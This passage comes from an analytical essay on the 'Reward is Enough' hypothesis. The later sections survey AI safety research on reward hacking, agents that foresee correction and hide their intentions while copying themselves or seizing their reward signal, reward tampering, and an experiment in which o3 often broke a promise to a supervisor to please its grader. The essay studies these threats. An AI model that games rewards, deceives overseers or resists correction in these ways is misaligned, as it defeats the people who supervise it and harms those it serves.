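Abel and colleagues, who included Precup and Singh from the 2021 paper, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the reward can depend only on the agent's current position and move. A simpler example has two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and the task is to press a different colour in each room. Red then blue and blue then red are right, while red twice and blue twice are wrong. The two right answers together use the same four button presses as the two wrong ones. If each press earns a fixed reward, the right answers therefore earn the same in total as the wrong ones, so they can't both earn more than both of the wrong ones. Letting the agent remember its first press solves the problem.

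Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random tasks at a time in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs to know the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

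Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words, whose meaning lies in what they refer to. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know which behaviours it makes preferable to others. They think researchers have only begun to explore ways of connecting rewards to their meanings, and mention recent work on goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

All these results are about which goals a reward can express, so they bear directly on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues say they are addressing. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true, because an agent that could never learn the button task might still learn to see, plan and talk in pursuit of food. Abel and colleagues left to future work whether reward can produce the right "attributes of cognition". The formal framework of "Reward is Enough" also lets the environment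 compute each reward from the full history, so a task that merely requires memory is no obstacle. The theorems would count against the paper if no scalar could express the goals that animals actually have.

### What animals maximise

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals pursue many goals, even if evolution favours only reproductive success. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company. Regulating salt alone involves signals from taste receptors, the gut and sensors that monitor the concentration of the blood. The drives also differ in urgency, since an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days.

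Dopamine measures errors in predicting reward, so it isn't the all-purpose reward signal it might appear to be. The brain releases it when a reward is better than expected, but not when the reward arrives as predicted. Vamplew and colleagues add that even a single error signal could serve many objectives, and Byrnes's separate training signals support the same point. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) collects more recent studies suggesting that dopamine isn't one uniform signal either, because individual neurons respond to errors about different features.

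The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area behind the forehead, seems to compare different goods on a common scale. But food is worth more on that scale to a hungry animal, and drink to a thirsty one. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that these shifts in relative value limit any account with a single objective.

The natural reply is that a single reward could depend on the state of the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as whatever brings the body back towards its ideal state. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022), a model of salt appetite, gives the formula. A quantity called the drive, *D*, adds up how far each bodily variable is from its target, and the reward is the amount by which *D* falls. In a simple version with squared distances:

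D = (water shortfall)² + (food shortfall)²

reward = D before − D after

An animal that is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of food has a *D* of 36 + 4 = 40. Drinking 2 units lowers *D* to 16 + 4 = 20 and earns a reward of 20. Eating 2 units instead lowers *D* to 36 and earns 4. Once the animal has drunk its fill, eating 2 units still earns 4, but drinking 2 more earns −4. The relative reward for food and water therefore changes with the animal's needs, even though the animal always receives a single number. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same idea to dopamine responses that vary with the need for salt.

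This reply mostly works, and it fits the 2021 paper, which treats a squirrel's stomach as part of its environment. Differences in speed are not a major obstacle, because pain can bring a large loss at once while the loss from hunger builds up slowly. The model shows that separate drives and shifting values are compatible with a scalar reward. It doesn't show that brains have only one reward signal, since something has to measure water and food separately before the formula can combine them.

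Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives is compatible with scalar reward. They object that an animal must keep its body within survivable limits, so it may treat a drive as a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. Suppose an animal can forage far away, for 10 units of food and a 10% risk of attack, or nearby, for 2 units and no risk, and must keep its average risk to 5%. Its best plan is to go far away half the time. No scalar reward makes that plan better than every alternative. Either one place is better, and the animal should always go there, or the two are equally good, and it has no reason to stop at half. A limit like this violates independence, because a forbidden plan can become acceptable when mixed with a safe one.

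The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that animals have goals of this kind. A limit that kills an animal when crossed differs from a limit on average risk. Death ends all future reward, so an animal that maximised a scalar would already have a strong reason to avoid it. Settling the question would require evidence that real animals stay within a limit on average risk even when slightly more risk would bring them much more food.

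### Changing priorities

The best argument for separate rewards is practical. In multi-objective RL, an agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn good policies for many trade-offs at once, including ones that nobody wants yet.

Suppose a self-driving car can take a fast route, which uses 30 minutes and 6 litres of fuel, or a slow one, which uses 40 minutes and 4 litres. If a litre counts as much as 2 minutes, the fast route is better, with a total of 42 against 48. If fuel then triples in price, a litre counts as much as 6 minutes, and the slow route is better, with a total of 64 against 66. An agent that has learned the minutes and litres separately can recalculate the totals and switch routes immediately, but one that has only ever seen the totals has to learn the new ones from experience.

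Designers could instead show a scalar agent the price of fuel and train it on many different prices, but they would have to foresee that the price might change. Some multi-objective methods do something similar, feeding the weights for each objective into a single network and varying them during training. An agent that started with one reward could also develop separate internal rewards, as animals did through evolution. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it more practical to build in separate rewards from the start. None of this shows that a scalar agent can't become intelligent, since it can always learn again. But Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as "a flexible ability to achieve goals", and an agent that has to relearn its job whenever priorities change is not very flexible.

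Someone still has to supply the separate rewards, and most of the research assumes that they exist. The usual way of training a model on human feedback turns people's comparisons into a single score, which can mix up different criteria. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method that learns a separate reward from each stream of feedback and trains a set of policies for different trade-offs between them. So far the method targets continuous control problems, which involve steering and movement. Even with separate rewards, an agent can adapt quickly only to new priorities among the objectives it has already learned about. If people start to care about noise, and nobody has measured it, the agent has to start over.

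## What reward maximisation implies for safety

Silver and colleagues use the example of a pebble-collecting agent to show that intelligence doesn't depend on a carefully chosen reward. The agent earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To earn more, it may have to recognise pebbles, find the right beaches and understand how tides move stones. Later it may quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better technology, build a corporation or persuade people to help.

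Vamplew and colleagues found the pebble-collecting example "strikingly similar" to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource to make as many paperclips as possible. Silver and colleagues end their example with the agent building a corporation, but the reward gives the agent no reason to stop there. Every pebble earns the same reward, whether it comes from a beach or a sea wall and however many the agent has already collected.

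Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent's intelligence may depend little on which goal it has. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, an agent's intelligence is not evidence that its goal is good. Nor are its social skills, since their list of useful abilities includes bluffing and hiding information. Vamplew and colleagues imagine software agents that trade solar power for households. An agent might earn more reward by making bluff bids, but its neighbours would not accept them.

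"Reward is Enough" does not discuss safety or recommend a particular reward for a general AI. Its critics accept that safety was not its subject, but they find the omission worrying because the paper calls on others to help build such a system.

### Keeping the objectives separate

Even a sensible reward can lead to bad behaviour. Suppose an inspector gives the kitchen robot 8 points if it has washed the dishes, but 10 if it has hidden them in a cupboard, because hiding them clears the counters sooner. A robot that maximises its score will hide them. This is called reward hacking, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of it. The paper calls a stand-in for the true reward unhackable if raising the stand-in's expected total can never lower the true reward's expected total. The inspector's score fails this test, because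 switching from washing to hiding raises the score and leaves the kitchen dirtier.

Vamplew and colleagues add that moral philosophers and cultures disagree about what a machine should value, and that the engineers who build a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. They conclude that nobody should expect to specify the rewards correctly at the first attempt, so they want systems that people can inspect and revise. This is their safety argument for giving an agent a separate reward for each objective.

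They propose a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent first learns a set of policies that suit different trade-offs, then selects the one that best fits the current priorities and acts on it. An overseer, which could be a person or another AI, reviews the results at regular intervals and after anything goes wrong. The repair depends on the fault:

| What went wrong | What changes |
|---|---|
| The agent struck the wrong balance between objectives | The overseer selects another policy that the agent has already learned |
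| The agent misjudged the consequences of its actions | The agent gets more training |
| Nobody had included an objective that matters | Designers change the system itself |

In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises the parrot as an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost output. If there is time, it should ask a person or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report its decision for review.

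In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that an agent with separate objectives could explain its decisions more fully. It could report that it turned left because this took only a few seconds longer and halved the risk of hitting someone, whereas an agent that has only ever received a combined score can report little more than that left scored higher. In their own experiments on avoiding side effects, they sometimes found it much harder and slower to tune a single-objective agent to behave safely. But multi-objective methods generally need more computing power and made up less than 1% of RL research at the time of the post.

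One reader of the post asked what the approach offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. The reply was that designers could encode several ethical frameworks as separate objectives and have the agent seek the best compromise when they conflict. Someone would still have to turn each framework into numbers, and an agent can hack any of those numbers. A separate score for honesty would help the robot's owner only if it accounted for the dishes in the cupboard.

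Keeping objectives separate makes a bad trade-off easier to find and fix, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has measured the right things. Vamplew and colleagues admit that oversight may fail with a superhuman system, which might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for them to follow. They still think oversight is worth attempting.

### A reward that users can correct

By 2025, Silver and Sutton had addressed the paperclip problem directly. They accept that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement does not seem steerable towards whatever people want, and they propose a reward function that changes with the user's feedback. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. The output is still a single number, which fits Sutton's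 2015 comment, recalled by Vamplew and colleagues, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, in which the agent maximises its current reward at the lower level while the system changes the reward function at the upper level to improve the user's feedback. Suppose a fitness agent earns one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep. If it sends the user on late-night walks, the user takes 15,000 steps and sleeps 5 hours, which earns 20 points. A more balanced day of 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep earns 16. The tired user complains, and the system triples the value of sleep. The walks now earn 30 points and the balanced day earns 32, so the agent recommends the balanced day instead.

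In the paperclip case, signs of human concern would change the reward "before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's resources". Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits them. They write that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

They expect two other safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is distressing people and change its behaviour. Physical experiments also take time, which may slow an AI's attempts to improve itself, though it would not slow research that runs entirely on computers. But they acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

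### Why correction might fail

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of RL agents. He argues that the proposal for controlling them would fail and produce something like a human sociopath, which cooperates only while cooperation serves its own ends.

Byrnes starts with reward hacking. In the video game Coast Runners, a boat scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. A capable fitness agent could strap the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent whose reward is the user's Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent could respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, but Byrnes replies that it could also force people to produce the happy signals,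 or alter them so that they do.

Byrnes reads the bi-level proposal as a small learning system inside the reward function. It has its own "good" and "bad" buttons and adjusts the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. He calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks every possible setting of the weights would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously. In the fitness example, if the paint shaker registers 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours, that day scores higher than the balanced day whatever the weight on sleep, as long as steps have any positive weight.

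Byrnes concedes that he may have misread a vague description. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in much more data than a step count, and it could learn to penalise the shaker after the user complains. But this works only if the user discovers the trick and the agent leaves them free to complain.

Goal misgeneralisation would be a problem even if the reward were right. Byrnes describes agents that choose between plans using a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Training brings the estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ when the agent thinks of something new. People who have never taken an addictive drug may avoid it because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. Some people with an addiction take medicine that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding,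 which amounts to editing their own reward function. It would be alarming if a machine did the same when its designers were relying on the reward function to control it.

An agent that keeps learning usually corrects errors in its reward estimates, because it updates an estimate when an action brings less reward than expected. Byrnes points out that the correction comes too late if the action was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function. The error also persists if the agent deliberately avoids the experience that would correct it.

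Developers today deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable systems. It stops working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and plan around it. Such an agent might hide its intentions while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere. Earlier warning signs might not help much, because developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and think they had solved the problem.

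This argument assumes that the agent's goals conflict with people's interests, and Byrnes gives a reason to expect such a conflict. Someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and what queuing leads to, but has no reason to join him unless they already want ice cream. Most people also have innate drives to fit in and to care about others, so watching him may make them a little more inclined to queue. An RL agent would lack those drives unless its reward function supplied them, and nobody yet knows how to write such a function. Language models are different, in his view, because pretraining on human text leads them to imitate human behaviour directly.

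Giving agents only short-term goals might reduce the danger. Byrnes notes that other researchers at DeepMind have studied a technique called MONA, meant to stop an AI from carrying out long-term strategies that people don't understand. But Silver and Sutton want agents that can find such strategies, so restricting agents in this way would mean giving up much of what they hope to gain.

One commenter suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might concede that the proposal is incomplete but argue that researchers will have time to improve it before AI can do irreversible damage. Byrnes answered that nobody can know the problem is solvable until someone solves it, though he thinks a solution probably exists because some very capable people are also kind.

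Another commenter suggested that reward hacking might hold back AI's abilities before it became dangerous. An AI that learns to write papers which look good but are wrong is not much use for research, so developers would have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes replied that developers could have someone press a reward button only when sure of the result, for example that the AI had really earned $1 billion. That would work until the AI could seize the button. The same method would not produce trustworthy safety research, though, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments and may never find out.

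The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. User feedback can improve a weak agent's reward, as in the fitness example, and Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. But Silver and Sutton do not explain how correction would continue once an agent could prevent it, and Byrnes has not shown that agents will reach that point before researchers find a better reward function.

### Whether trained agents want reward

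The paperclip comparison assumes that an agent trained with reward will try to get as much of it as possible. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that RL will not usually produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions came before it, and those need not be about reward.

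Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting, grasping and binning rubbish. Later the robot learns what the button does. If the robot pressed it, it would come to care more about the button and less about rubbish, so a robot that cares about clean floors has a reason not to press it. Turner also points out that evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but people don't make every choice to maximise their number of descendants.

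Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes has an incentive to interfere with its reward. If people send the agent a large reward whenever the kitchen is clean, it can hypothesise that its goal is a clean kitchen or that its goal is for the reward to be sent. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen. If it takes control of the signal and sends itself a reward while the kitchen is dirty, the reward still arrives, as the second hypothesis predicts. No observation can refute that hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take control of the signal.

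The two arguments start from different assumptions:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | An idealised planner that learns its goal from observations | A network trained by policy-gradient methods, which adjust its behaviour directly |
| What reward does | Provides evidence about the goal | Strengthens the computations that led to it |
| What else the argument needs | The agent has many ways to act and can outwit people who try to stop it | The agent develops other goals first and doesn't try every possible action |
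| Expected result | The agent takes control of its reward | The agent mostly pursues things that went along with reward in training |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* summarises the assumption about outwitting people by comparing the contest to playing Go against AlphaGo. The researchers concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". That conclusion depends heavily on how closely real agents resemble the idealised one. Turner's objection is strong for agents that never reason about reward but weaker for agents that predict reward and plan to obtain it.

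If Turner is right, that would not make RL safe. Designers would find it harder to predict an agent's goals from the reward they wrote, and a robot that cares only about rubbish could still resist people who tried to change that goal. The reward-is-enough hypothesis would survive, because it concerns an agent's abilities rather than its goals.

In the comments on his essay, Byrnes takes a position between the two. He expects agents to want the real-world events that usually come just before reward, such as someone pressing the button. Such an agent might seize the button without caring about the wire behind it, but that difference would hardly matter to the person holding the button.

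### Evidence from language models

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they have been trained on text about reward before RL begins. Turner acknowledged this in a note added in 2025, accepting that RL could then strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of isolated bugs, partly because these models can reason about how people evaluate them.

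It is hard to test whether a model is seeking reward. A model trying to please its grader (the person or program that assigns the reward) behaves just like one trying to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards proper work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, addressed this problem by changing what a model believed about the grader. They used specially written documents that described the grader as rewarding one kind of behaviour or another, then checked whether the model's choices changed to match.

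In one test, researchers made a version of OpenAI's o3, from late in a capabilities-focused training run, choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, but 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. A fixed preference for honesty or for finishing the task would not explain this gap. The model often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning, and the tendency to choose what the grader rewarded generally grew during RL training.

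Højmark and colleagues also trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. On average, the original model shifted its behaviour by 33% towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, and the reward-hacking version by 86%. Because the researchers induced the hacking deliberately, the result shows that such training can increase this shift, but not how often ordinary training does.

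These results count against the idea that RL only strengthens habits that have nothing to do with reward. They fit Cohen and colleagues' concern that an agent may come to care about the reward signal instead of what it stands for. They do not show that the models want reward for its own sake, since a model might please its grader as a means to something else. The models in these tests also did not have to take control of the reward to get it, as Cohen's idealised agent would. An earlier experiment supports Turner's view on that point. When Anthropic researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, it almost never did so.
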